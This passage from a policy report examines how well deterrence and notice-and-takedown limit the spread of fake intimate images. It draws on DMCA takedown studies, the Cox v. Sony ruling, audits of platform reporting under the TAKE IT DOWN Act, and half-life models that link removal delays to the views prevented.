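With k = 0.2 and d = 0.5, the law stops one would-be sharer in ten. In Pennycook's experiment, people knowingly did 16% of the sharing of false headlines, and this k is a little above that. The value of d is a guess. If R was 0.9, it falls to 0.81, and the average cascade shrinks from 10 shares to 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. If R was 0.5, it falls to 0.45, and the average cascade shrinks only from 2 shares to about 1.8. The table adds other values and the earlier broadcast example.

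| Knowing sharers (k) | Portion of them deterred (d) | R = 0.9 | R = 0.5 | 150 direct reshares, then R = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 10 | 2 | 201 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 196 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 175 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 107 |

The second row is closer to what Arnold and colleagues found in France, and in that case the law achieves very little. The last row might describe a fake nude that goes around a school, where most people who forward it know what they are doing. Even a threat that half of them ignore would then cut the broadcast nearly in half. This is the best case for punishing sharers, but it depends on a value of d that nobody has measured for this material.

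The calculation also treats every sharer alike. Suppose instead that 10% of sharers, the heavy ones, generate 80% of all further shares. Keep k at 0.2 and let the threat still stop half of the knowing sharers overall, but none of the heavy ones. It must then stop about 56% of the others. R falls only from 0.9 to

0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.56) ≈ 0.88.

The law stops as many people as before, so the original still gets 0.81 direct reshares on average. The average cascade is 1 + 0.81/(1 − 0.88), or about 7.8 shares instead of 5.3, and roughly half the benefit is gone.

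If the threat stops 90% of the knowing heavy sharers and 46% of the others, the average falls to about 4.3. Kazaa was closer to this second case because the industry singled out the heaviest users and could find them. American prosecutors are also singling out the most prolific uploaders of sexual fakes, which may frighten others like them. But a heavy sharer of fakes can hide or work from abroad more easily than a Kazaa user could.

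All of these figures are based on the assumption that when one person decides not to share something, nobody else sends it to the same people. Kazaa's users could still find their songs after most heavy sharers had cut back, because a few copies were enough. Similarly, if thirty pupils would have forwarded a picture to the same group of friends and the law stops twelve of them, the other eighteen can still show it to everybody in the group.

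## How notice and takedown has worked for copyright

If the platform deletes the picture, none of the thirty pupils can repost it from there, whatever they know about it and whether or not they fear the law. How well takedown works therefore depends largely on whether platforms act on complaints and whether the complaints are sound. Copyright has the longest record on both, because copyright owners have been sending takedown notices to American websites since 1998.

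### The procedure in section 512

Section 512 of the DMCA shields internet services from paying damages when their users infringe copyright. Hosts, search engines and services that store temporary copies keep this safe harbour only if they respond to takedown notices. Companies that only provide an internet connection don't have to respond, but every service must have a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

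The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* sets out the steps. The copyright owner sends the host a signed notice that identifies her work, gives the location of the copy, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. She does not need to have registered the work. The host must remove the copy "expeditiously" and tell the uploader. The law sets no deadline in hours, but the Office expects large services to act faster than small ones. The uploader can send a counter-notice, but the host must then wait at least 10 business days (two weeks) before restoring the material, even if the uploader is plainly in the right. The host must restore it within 14 business days unless the owner reports that she has sued the uploader.

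A host can legally ignore a notice, but it then loses the safe harbour for that material and has to defend itself in court. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed, so a host with money to lose has had good reason to comply.

A host can also lose protection without a notice if it actually knows of infringing material or is aware of facts that make the infringement apparent. Courts have read this narrowly. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), a federal appeals court held that the service must know about specific infringing items, so general awareness that a site is full of pirated clips is not enough. Ochoa (2026) explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that a broader reading would force services to look for infringement, which the statute does not require. In practice, a host usually learns about specific infringing items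 from a notice.

### The penalty for a false notice

The complainant and the uploader take different legal risks. The complainant swears under penalty of perjury only that he is authorised to act for the owner. To contest the removal, the uploader must swear under the same penalty that he believes it was a mistake, give his name and address, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court.

A person who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing owes damages and legal costs. This poses little threat to a careless complainant, as *Lenz v. Universal* (2015) shows. In 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song, and Universal Music had YouTube take it down. The video was back after about six weeks. Lenz sued, and eight years later a federal appeals court ruled that a complainant must consider fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed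 uses such as criticism and parody, before sending a notice. But the complainant only has to believe honestly that the use is unlawful, even if that belief is unreasonable. The parties settled in 2018, and no court ever awarded Lenz damages.

So an actual knowledge standard protects careless complainants here in the same way that it protects people who share a fake without thinking.

### A sample from 108 million requests

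The most thorough study of the system is *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016). The researchers surveyed or interviewed nearly three dozen services and senders of notices, then checked samples of real requests by hand. A gift from Google paid part of the costs, and the researchers report that no funder saw the results before publication.

Most of the services interviewed received few notices and had staff read them. Others received hundreds of thousands or millions a year, generated by software that searches the web for infringing copies, and had switched to processing them automatically. Some had gone beyond what the law requires by filtering uploads, using hash matching to block files they had already removed, or letting trusted rightsholders take material down themselves. Automatic processing tended to lead to these extra measures as the number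 of notices grew. Small services worried that a sudden surge in notices would force them to buy systems they couldn't afford.

Urban and colleagues obtained every request from May to October 2013 in Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices. There were more than 108 million, and 99.8% were for Google to remove a link from its web search. Law students and the researchers compared a random sample of 1,826 requests with the pages they targeted.

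In 4.2% of the sampled requests, the target clearly did not match the copyrighted work. A record industry group complaining about songs by the singer Usher targeted the film *The House of Usher*. A company working for HBO, which makes the talk show *Real Time with Bill Maher*, reported the 280th page of results for "real estate agent". Some senders were still reporting links to Megaupload, a file-sharing site, more than a year after the American authorities shut it down. 28.4% of requests had other features that raised questions about their validity.

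Google Image Search received far fewer requests, mostly from individuals and small businesses. In a separate sample of 1,732 of these requests, 70.2% raised serious questions about their validity. But one person had sent nearly 53% of the sample, and none of her requests concerned copyright. When hers were excluded, 36.8% of the remaining requests raised serious questions.

| Question raised by the request | Web Search | Image Search, without the one prolific sender |
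|---|---|---|
| Work or material not clearly identified, or another formal defect | 15.4% | 2.9% |
| Possible fair use | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Complaint not about copyright | 2.3% | 15.1% |
| Doubtful ownership | Not given | 6.1% |
| At least one question, including minor ones not listed | 28.4% | 36.8% |

The errors in notices sent by professional senders' software were mostly failures to identify the right material, whereas amateurs knew what they wanted removed but often had no copyright claim to it. Automation is therefore only part of the problem. An earlier study of 876 notices from 2002 to 2005, when people still wrote most notices, found serious questions about the underlying claim in 31% of them.

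### Why "questionable" does not mean "wrongly removed"

A questionable request may still be justified. The most common defect in the web search sample was a link to a page listing several works, which made it hard to tell which one the sender meant. If the page belonged to a pirate site, the work was probably there and the copy was probably illegal. A fair use defence might also fail in court. Urban and colleagues say that nobody could call these requests invalid without investigating further.

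They also counted requests rather than removals. Google said it was removing about 97.5% of what people reported around that time. If that rate applied to the sample, Google would have granted about nine in ten of the questionable requests even if every refusal fell on one of them. Nobody knows how many of those it granted concerned lawful material. Removing a search result also leaves the page online, though harder to find.

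Other features of the study make its figures too low. In 26% of cases the reviewers couldn't examine the material because it was gone, and they gave the sender the benefit of the doubt. If they could detect mismatches only in the other 74%, the mismatch rate among those requests was 5.7%, not 4.2%. Google had also left out of the archive some of the requests it rejected.

The study gives good evidence that many notices deserve a second look and rarely get one. It can't provide a rate of over-removal.

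### Five billion links and 2.5 billion claims

Request volumes have grown greatly since 2013. Google received more than 5 billion removal requests for its search engine in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. Link-Busters, which works for book publishers, sent over 3.2 billion of them. Google removed about 54% of the reported links. Another 35% weren't in its index yet, so it put them on a blocklist to keep them from ever appearing. About 8% were duplicates, and Google declined to act on roughly 3%.

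That 3% is not an error rate, because Google probably approves requests automatically unless something looks wrong. It is also better at noticing a mistaken request against Wikipedia or the *New York Times* than one against an obscure blog. Link-Busters seems fairly accurate, because it reports only a limited set of sites mostly devoted to pirated books.

YouTube deals with most copyright complaints without a takedown notice. Its Content ID system compares every upload with reference files that rightsholders supply. When it finds a match, it blocks the video, tracks its views or pays the rightsholder the advertising income, as the rightsholder has chosen. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that the system made about 2.5 billion claims that year for 4,454 active rightsholders, who chose to take the money in over 90% of cases.

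Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of these claims, or 0.51%, and won about 67% of the disputes. They usually won because the claimant dropped the claim or didn't respond within 30 days, so no neutral person decided who was right. YouTube's procedure left 10,698 disputes unresolved, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

The low dispute rate could mean that nearly all the claims are correct, or that people don't bother to object. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026, preliminary draft) points towards the second explanation. The researchers uploaded music whose copyright status they knew. Content ID was generally good at recognising the music, but it flagged nearly half of the uploads that it should have left alone. One reason is that YouTube doesn't ask rightsholders when a copyright expires, so a claim can continue after the copyright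 has ended. The sample was built to include music that nobody should claim, so the figure doesn't mean that half of all claims are wrong. But it does show that a system can match files accurately and still get the legal position wrong, and that a dispute rate of 0.51% is weak evidence of accuracy.

An uploader who loses only a few dollars of advertising income may decide that disputing a claim isn't worth the time. Anyone who appeals also risks a formal takedown and a strike against the channel. In the second half of 2023, uploaders appealed 6% of the disputes they lost, though more than half of all appeals succeeded.

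Formal counter-notices are even rarer outside YouTube, and the services that Urban and colleagues interviewed generally called the procedure impractical. In late 2023, YouTube uploaders filed counter-notices against 7.5% of the removals requested through the site's public web form. YouTube refused to forward about three-quarters of the counter-notices it received, because they lacked required details such as an address or didn't explain why the uploader had a right to use the material. For example, one uploader explained that he had credited the owner. Many of these refusals were no doubt correct, but the process is evidently too hard for most people who try it.

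### Notices against critics

In the same half-year, YouTube refused to remove about 13% of the videos reported through its web form. In roughly half of those cases, its reviewers thought the complainant was probably lying about owning the copyright. It refused to remove only 0.42% of the reported videos because of fair use or a similar exception. Urban and colleagues saw a possible fair use in 7% to 12% of the search takedown requests they read. The two samples aren't comparable, but the gap suggests that YouTube is much better at catching impostors than at protecting lawful quotation.

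According to YouTube, some of the impostors are political actors trying to censor political speech, companies trying to suppress criticism of their products, or "reputation managers" using copyright complaints against videos they consider defamatory. Others copy a video, pretend to have published it first and then report the original. YouTube doesn't report how common each type is. The overall share of false ownership claims hasn't improved since, and was again above 6% of web form requests in 2025. That is more than ten times the rate for YouTube's other tools, which only approved rightsholders can use.

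In 2003 students and activists published internal emails from Diebold, a maker of voting machines, in which employees discussed faults in the machines. Diebold sent copyright notices to the companies hosting the emails and was sued over them. A federal judge ruled in 2004 that Diebold had knowingly misrepresented its rights, because no reasonable copyright owner could have thought that copyright protected the emails about technical problems from this use. Diebold paid $125,000.

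In 2013 the press officer of a British group called Straight Pride UK used a takedown notice to get a student journalist's blog post removed. The post quoted the press officer's emailed answers to the student's questions. The student and the blog's host sued, and in 2015 a court awarded them about $25,000 after the press officer failed to appear.

### Files that come back

Rightsholders complain that the procedure fails them too. A notice covers a particular copy at a particular address, so when somebody uploads the same work again, the owner has to find the new copy and send another notice. The record company UMG argued that Veoh, a video site, should have used its hash matching to block repeat uploads, but a federal appeals court held in 2013 that the safe harbour did not require this.

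In a May 2020 report on section 512, the Copyright Office largely sided with rightsholders. It concluded that the balance Congress intended was now askew and suggested adjustments to the law, but it did not recommend a duty to keep removed files down. According to Arnórsson and colleagues, the report also records complaints that Content ID shuts out smaller copyright owners. Their own test supports this complaint, since Content ID flagged about 90% of works from the major labels but only about half of those from other labels.

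According to a white paper from ICLE, an American law and economics think tank, courts have been too lax in interpreting the duty to close repeat infringers' accounts. This matters because closing an account is the only part of the procedure aimed at the person who keeps uploading.

The Google figures support the rightsholders' description of an endless chase. The three most reported domains of 2025 all belonged to Anna's Archive, a search engine for pirated books, and many of the 1.7 billion links that Google hadn't yet indexed were new addresses for sites that rightsholders had reported before. But because these figures count links rather than readers, they can't show how much piracy there would have been without the notices. The most troublesome sites are also often abroad and ignore American notices, and a stricter duty on law-abiding hosts wouldn't solve that jurisdictional problem.

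The European Union requires more of large video platforms than the United States does. They can avoid liability for infringing uploads only if they make their best efforts to obtain licences and to prevent removed works from returning.

### Cox v. Sony

The American system is based on the assumption that a service that ignores notices may have to pay for its users' infringements. In March 2026 the Supreme Court made such liability much less likely.

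Sony and other record companies sent Cox, an internet access provider, over 163,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing music in 2013 and 2014. Cox gave subscribers up to 13 strikes. It closed 32 accounts for repeat infringement in those two years, and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the damages but agreed that Cox was liable for contributory infringement, because it knew which customers were infringing and kept serving them.

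All nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing either that the provider encouraged infringement or that its service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about an infringer and failing to cut him off is not enough. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed with the result but would have left open other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting. Sotomayor wrote that the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence".

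Knowledge alone therefore no longer makes a service liable for contributory infringement. The effect on hosts is less certain. Ochoa points out that an access provider has nothing to take down, because the transfer is over by the time a notice arrives, and that Congress exempted such providers from the takedown procedure for this reason. A host can still remove the file. But Thomas wrote about service providers in general, so a host that merely leaves a reported file up could argue that it hasn't encouraged anyone to infringe either.

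Hosts still have reasons to comply. The Court did not change vicarious liability, which applies to a service that can control the infringement and profits directly from it. Many hosts also operate in Europe or have licensing deals with the companies that send the notices. All the Google and YouTube figures above predate the ruling, so they can't show whether hosts have since become slower to remove material.

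The *Cox* ruling has little direct bearing on fake nudes. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a platform that ignores a valid request itself breaks the law, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that the platform was responsible for what its user did. *Cox* does suggest that a legislature that wants platforms to act on notices should write that duty into the statute, as Congress did in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, instead of relying on courts to infer liability from knowledge.

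### How synthetic media differs

A copyright complaint identifies an original work that a reviewer can compare with the alleged copy. Urban's reviewers could tell without further investigation that *The House of Usher* was not an Usher song. A moderator who receives a complaint about a nude has no original to compare it with and no record of whether the woman consented. Content ID also depends on studios supplying their films in advance, but the victim of a fake can't supply it before someone has made it.

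The senders also differ. Publishers pay Link-Busters to search for copies around the clock, but a woman depicted in fakes usually has to search for them alone, and may not know that they exist. The requests to Google Image Search are probably a better guide than the billions of automated ones to what platforms will receive from people like her. More than a third of the Image Search requests were questionable, even excluding the one prolific sender. But her complaint is simpler than most of those, because she doesn't need to understand fair use to say that she is the person in the picture and didn't agree to it, so honest mistakes should be less common.

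A person shown in a fake usually can't use the copyright takedown procedure, because the rights in a photograph normally belong to whoever took it. Some victims have sent copyright notices against fakes anyway.

Copyright holders also settle many disputes for money. A studio that finds its film on YouTube can leave it up and collect the advertising income, and the uploader keeps his audience. A woman in a fake nude needs the image removed, so a similar bargain wouldn't help her. She also lacks the studios' bargaining power. YouTube built Content ID while Viacom was suing it for $1 billion and the music labels were threatening to sue.

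## Whether platforms remove synthetic intimate images when notified

Before May 2026, no federal law required platforms to remove fake nudes, and Section 230 blocked most lawsuits. A woman depicted in one could not threaten a platform as Viacom had threatened YouTube, so she had to rely on the platform's own rules. X banned non-consensual nudity, including deepfakes, and promised to suspend the people who first posted it. In 2024, researchers tested whether X removed such images when someone reported them.

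### Fifty images on X

For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to make pictures of five fictional women, each naked from the waist up with her face visible. They ran the pictures through facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. Then they opened ten X accounts and posted all five pictures from each, with hashtags such as "#porn" and no caption.

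The researchers waited at least ten days to see whether X would find the 50 posts by itself, and it did not. They then reported each post separately, using accounts in the invented women's names. They filed half of the reports through X's form for non-consensual nudity, claiming that the picture showed the woman reporting it and had been posted without her consent. They filed the other half through the copyright form, claiming that she owned the picture.

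| | Copyright form | Non-consensual nudity form |
|---|---|---|
| Details that only this form required | Street address, link to the original, legal declaration | Official ID |
| Time from posting to report | 17 to 19 days | 10 to 12 days |
| Images removed within three weeks | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Time from report to removal | 13 to 25 hours, average 20.3 | None removed |
| Action against the five posting accounts | Temporary suspension of all five | None |
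| Average views per post | 7.4 | 9.1 |

X seemed to handle the copyright reports in batches, since each woman's images disappeared within minutes of each other. The 25 removals may therefore reflect only about five decisions. Even so, luck is unlikely to explain why only copyright reports led to removals. If X made ten decisions, one per woman on each form, and granted five regardless of the form, the chance that all five would be copyright decisions is 1 in 252.

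### Whether the law explains the difference

Li, the lead author, told Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, that "legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't". This is the most natural reading of the results, since in 2024 a platform risked large damages by ignoring a copyright notice but very little by ignoring a nudity report.

However, the two kinds of report differed in other ways. The copyright reports were longer, because X had asked for more information after receiving a short one in a pretest. The nudity form asked for official ID, which an invented woman does not have. If X set those reports aside for lack of genuine ID, a real victim might have had more success. This is less likely because X did not reply to the nudity reports, whereas it had asked for the details missing from the short copyright report. But the audit cannot rule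 it out.

The posts also had almost no audience. This was true of both groups, so it can't explain the gap between them, but X might have acted on nudity reports about posts that thousands of people had seen. The audit covered one platform and five young white women, so it does not show how other companies treated such reports or whether X treated other victims differently.

Even if the law caused the difference, a new duty may not work as quickly as the old one. X was receiving more than 150,000 copyright notices a year and had had many years to set up a process for them. The audit compared that process with one that X had apparently neglected. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives X a reason to build a similar process for intimate images, but the audit can't show how long that will take or how well it will work.

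X also seems to have done little to check the 25 successful reports. The women did not exist, their street addresses were randomly generated, and probably nobody owned the copyright in the pictures. X still removed every image and suspended every account. The threat of liability seems to have made X act on reports but not verify them.

### Why copyright is a poor substitute

A victim who read about the audit might use the copyright form, even though victims usually don't own the rights to the picture. If someone ran her selfie through a nudifying app, she might argue that the fake copies her photograph, but the law on this is unsettled.

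She would also have to give her name and address, which platforms pass on to the person who posted the image. In the audit, X emailed the complete copyright report to the suspended accounts. This could be dangerous for a woman whose former partner made the fake and doesn't know where she lives now.

Many websites leave intimate images up after being notified. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,564 copyright notices about intimate images in the Lumen archive, covering about 70,500 web addresses, and checked daily whether the pages were still online. Only 4% had disappeared within 48 hours of the notice, and about 53% were still up at the end of the 61-day study period.

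Nearly all of these notices concerned commercial material, such as videos copied from performers' paid accounts. Only 50 came from cases where someone had shared private images or used them for blackmail. About 39% of the pages in those cases were still online after 50 days. The share online fell from 95% to 64% between the fifth and sixth days, which suggests that one or two sites removed a large group of pages at once. With so few notices, a single site could change the result considerably.

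The figures also don't show how often websites refuse a request. Lumen gets most of its notices from large companies such as Google, which people had asked to remove the pages from search results. Li and colleagues had no record of whether the victims had also contacted the smaller websites hosting the images. Some sites probably ignored a notice, but others may never have received one.

Google took a median of 11 to 12 days to remove a page from its results. It was faster in the private cases, removing 58% of pages within three days and 87% within a week.

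The researchers also identified the 13 websites that appeared most prominently in private cases over the previous two years. Twelve were small by the standards of the pornography industry, although even the least visited had about 1.6 million visitors a month. Ten of the 13 let people request removal on copyright grounds.

### Reporting forms since May 2026

Most large platforms had a form for reporting intimate deepfakes by the time the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty took effect. Indicator, a publication about online deception, checked 16 services between 12 and 19 May 2026 and found a way to report such images on all of them except Apple's App Store. X's app, for instance, now has an option to report content under the Act.

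Some of the forms were hard to find or confusing. Bluesky put its option under "Adult content" and apparently offered it only to people with an account. Snapchat's app did not mention deepfakes in any of the menus Indicator tried. YouTube had a special form for requests under the Act, but Indicator could not find a way to reach it from the app.

Indicator tested whether people could submit a request, but did not check what happened afterwards. X's nudity form would have passed the same test in 2024, even though it led to no removals that year.

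The rules that moderators apply after receiving a report also varied. Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026), in *Mapping the Burden*, went through the reporting process on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search between February and May 2026. They found that none of the platforms' guidelines defined consent. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, accepted any one of three signs that an image was non-consensual:

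- a vengeful context, such as the caption;
- an independent source, such as a police record or a news report;
- a report from the person in the image, or from somebody with the same name.

Google was stricter, because an image had to meet all of its conditions, including that the person was not currently being paid for the content. A performer who had sold some pictures and then found a fake of herself would probably meet this condition, but she might have to explain that the fake was not part of her paid work.

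Harlan and colleagues also warn about reporting tools that hide an image only from the person who reported it. A victim could then believe the platform had deleted the image while everyone else could still see it. They did much of their research before the deadline, so some platforms may have changed their procedures since.

### Enforcement and missing figures

In its May letters to 15 large companies, the FTC reminded them of their obligations but did not accuse them of breaking the law. The following week, when enforcement began, it warned 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, that they appeared to be breaking the law because they had no process for removal requests.

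A missing form is the easiest violation to prove, because an official can check the website for it. To prove that a platform failed to remove an image, the FTC needs a valid request, the time the platform received it, and evidence that the image was still online 48 hours later. Forms on nudify sites may not help many victims, since users can save the images and post them elsewhere. The companies that run these sites might also dispute that the duty applies to them. Harlan and colleagues find the Act unclear about businesses that make image-generation tools but don't describe themselves as hosts of users' content.

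The FTC relies largely on victims to learn about failed removals. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told people to complain on the agency's website if a platform had neither removed an image nor replied after 48 hours. By early December, the FTC did not appear to have published the number of complaints or announced a case against a platform for ignoring a request. The websites that federal prosecutors seized in June were accused of publishing fakes, which is a different violation.

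Six months is a short time for a federal investigation, so the apparent lack of cases doesn't show that platforms are complying or that the FTC is neglecting the law. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that she expected uneven enforcement, with few consequences for companies close to the Trump administration, particularly X. There has been too little enforcement to test her prediction.

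Platforms could settle part of the question by publishing how many requests they receive, how many they grant and how long they take, but the Act does not require them to. Meta's head of women's safety told Indicator that the company had already been compliant for several months, but the statement included no removal rate.

Nobody seems to have repeated the X audit under the new law. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a November study of sexual images made on X with its chatbot Grok, still relied on the 2024 audit in discussing X's reporting system. Since that audit, X has become a much larger source of such images. Harlan and colleagues cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images within days in late 2025.

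A repeat of the study would be harder to interpret than the original. The Act covers images of identifiable people, so a platform would probably not break it by leaving up a picture of an invented woman. Researchers could use pictures of volunteers instead, but the volunteers would have agreed to the posting, so their removal requests would falsely say that they had not. Researchers might do better to track real requests from victims or helplines, recording when the platform received each one and whether the image was still up 48 hours later.

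### Finding the images and proving the claim

The Act makes it fairly easy to prove a claim. Playboy's removal page, *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, asks for the signed request that the Act describes, but doesn't list official ID or evidence about consent as requirements. This spares a victim from having to prove that she never consented, which she can rarely do with a document. It also leaves moderators with little to judge by except her word, the image and its context.

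Finding the images is much harder. For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Americans after others had created or shared intimate images of them without their consent. One participant no longer had copies of the nude photos that someone had stolen from them in a Snapchat breach. To report the photos to Google, the participant had to find them on a website, take screenshots, submit the screenshots and then delete them. The participant did this five more times because reports failed or someone uploaded the photos again.

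The reporting tools sometimes conflicted with the ways people tried to protect themselves. One woman repeatedly blocked and unblocked a man who was threatening to share her photos on Reddit, then found she could no longer report him there. On Discord, deleting his messages removed the evidence she needed. An impersonator used another participant's erotic photos to solicit sex. Instagram made the participant choose between reporting impersonation, harassment and inappropriate content, so they searched online for advice on which category was most likely to work.

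Three of the 13 participants could stop reporting within a day, but at least seven spent months or years on it, and two were still reporting when the researchers interviewed them. Stopping did not always mean the images were gone, because some participants avoided looking for new copies. The researchers recruited some participants through a victim-support organisation, so difficult cases may be over-represented, but the study also left out people who gave up before trying to report anything.

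These interviews took place between April and August 2025, before platforms had to comply with the Act. The 48-hour deadline should help people whose reports went unanswered, but a victim must still find each site and learn how its form works, or authorise someone else to do it. Harlan and colleagues point out that a search engine or recommendation system may treat searches for an image as interest in it, and could then show it to more people. An abusive partner who has installed spyware on the victim's phone may also see her searches.

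Public figures may have staff who can do this work, but most victims probably don't. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* found that most conversations it confirmed as abusive targeted a single person, usually someone who looked like a woman. The study recommends that platforms design their systems for private individuals as well as celebrities, and look for repeated targeting of the same person. A platform that did this could find some images before the victim had to.

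Victims can pay for help but may struggle to tell which services are trustworthy. According to Indicator, a student found that advertisements for paid services can push platforms' free forms down the search results, and that some of those services don't specialise in intimate deepfakes. In October 2026 the FTC sued the operator of a "sextortion relief" service, accusing it of misleading customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the blackmail. A federal court temporarily halted the company's activities.

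## How removal speed determines the exposure prevented

Removing an image prevents only the views still to come, and for most posts that number falls quickly. If a victim spends a month looking for the image, removal can't undo the views it received during that month.

### How quickly posts get their views

The half-life of a post is the time it takes to get half of its views. Soon after Twitter began publishing view counts, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) measured it in *The Half-Life of a Tweet* by checking the counts of about 5,000 tweets over eleven hours and again after a day. The median tweet got half of its first-day views within 79.5 minutes. Nearly a third of tweets got no further views in the following two days, but the view counts of about one in 20 grew by more than half. Most of the tweets had very few views, so a popular fake may keep getting views for longer.

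Videos keep drawing views for longer. *Half-life of Youtube News Videos* (Sargsyan, Dutta and Pfeffer, 2025) tracked hourly views of 48,406 news videos from 75 countries and found that they took 7.3 hours on average to get half of their first-day views. Both studies count only first-day views, so the true half-lives are longer.

The widest comparison of platforms is *Lifespan (Half-Life) of Social Media Posts* by Graffius (2026), a consultant. He counts engagement (likes, shares and comments) over a post's whole life. He gives little detail about his method, and his half-life of zero minutes for TikTok is not credible, so the right-hand column below is only a rough guide.

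| Platform | Time to half of first-day views | Time to half of all engagement, from Graffius |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Facebook | Not measured | 86 minutes |
| Reddit | Not measured | 2.5 hours |
| Instagram | Not measured | 18 hours |
| YouTube | 7 hours (news only) | 10.6 days |
| Pinterest | Not measured | 4 months |

None of these figures is specific to synthetic intimate imagery.

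### What each hour of delay costs

If views decline with a constant half-life h, the share still to come after time T is

2^(−T/h),

and removal at time T prevents that share. Suppose h is 24 hours, the victim finds the image after one day, and the platform takes the full 48 hours that American law allows. Then T is 72 hours, and removal prevents 2⁻³, or 12.5%, of the views. The other 87.5% have already happened.

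An hour's delay before the complaint reduces the exposure prevented by the same amount as an hour's delay after it. The table compares the 48-hour limit with India's two-hour limit, keeping the half-life at 24 hours.

| Victim reports the image after | Views prevented, removal 48 hours later | Views prevented, removal 2 hours later |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 25% | 94% |
| 1 day | 12.5% | 47% |
| 3 days | 3% | 12% |
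| 7 days | 0.2% | 0.7% |

A fast platform helps a great deal if the victim finds the image at once. If she needs a week, neither deadline achieves much.

Real posts keep drawing engagement for longer than the formula predicts. A study of 2.6 million Facebook posts found that the median post got half of its engagement within three hours, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025). With a half-life of three hours, the formula leaves only 0.0015% of engagement after 48 hours, but the study found that 16.5% came after that point. The formula therefore describes the early burst of engagement much better than the long tail that follows.

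### Removal records from five platforms

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to submit records of their moderation decisions to a public database. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2024 records in which five platforms gave illegality as the reason for acting, and compares the date of each post with the date of its removal. It then fits the share of posts still online after t days to the curve e^(−t/τ), where τ is the mean delay before removal.

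| Platform | Records | Fitted mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

The averages hide big differences between types of content. About 92% of YouTube's records concern copyright, so its 286-day average reveals little about how it treats fakes. TikTok's figures are more useful because they include 12,271 records of non-consensual intimate images, with a mean delay of six days. The figures don't show how many of those images were synthetic.

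The records have serious flaws. Platforms report their own decisions and classify more than 99% of them as breaches of their own rules, not as illegal content. The sample may therefore leave out much of the illegal content they removed. Truong and colleagues excluded X because its records showed suspicious patterns that *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) had also pointed out. For the other platforms, the fitted delays may be too short, because some posts stayed up much longer than the curve predicts and the database omits illegal posts that were never removed.

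Most of the delay probably comes before anyone complains. In their 2024 transparency reports, most platforms reported a median of less than 24 hours from notice to action, but the curve fitted for Facebook implies a median of about 21 days from posting to removal. Truong and colleagues infer that illegal posts mostly circulate undetected, though they can't confirm this because the database doesn't record when a platform received a notice. The two sets of figures also cover different content. If the inference is right, a legal deadline can do little about the delay, because the deadline starts only with the notice. Cutting Facebook's response from a day to an hour would shorten a three-week delay by less than 5%.

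### A simulation of faster removal

To estimate how these delays affect exposure, Truong and colleagues simulated a social network of 10,006 accounts with about 1.8 million follower links derived from Twitter data. At each step, an account can post something new or reshare an item from its feed, favoring appealing, recent and popular items. Illegal posts have a constant chance of removal, which they set to produce a given mean delay. A removed post disappears from every feed. The researchers averaged 70 runs for each delay and compared them with 70 runs without removal.

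When the mean delay was below about nine hours, removal cut the amount of illegal content in feeds, its views and the number of users who saw it by 95% to 100%. With a mean delay of one day, views and the number of users who saw it fell by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal made almost no difference. TikTok and Facebook have mean delays below 46 days, and the other three platforms have far longer ones.

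In the model, illegal posts are as appealing as lawful ones, and popular posts are no easier to detect than obscure ones. The model leaves out recommended posts from strangers' accounts, which matter a lot on TikTok. The results barely changed with a different network or with illegal posting concentrated among fewer users.

There is reason for caution about the simulation's results for delays of less than a day, which may depend more on the length of its time step than on how quickly people see posts. The simulation appears to advance one day at a time, because it uses average daily activity and gives each illegal post one chance of removal per step. That chance is 1 − e^(−24/9), or 93%, for a mean delay of nine hours and 63% for a mean delay of one day. Both figures are close to the reductions in exposure that the simulation produced.

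The half-life formula gives another check. If delays vary around their mean τ in the way the simulation assumes, removal prevents on average

1/(1 + 0.69τ/h)

of the views. For a mean delay of one day, this is 59% if the half-life is also one day, but only 7% if it is 80 minutes. The simulated 60% may therefore be about right for a platform where posts last as long as they seem to on Instagram, and much too high for X.

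### What removals on Facebook prevented

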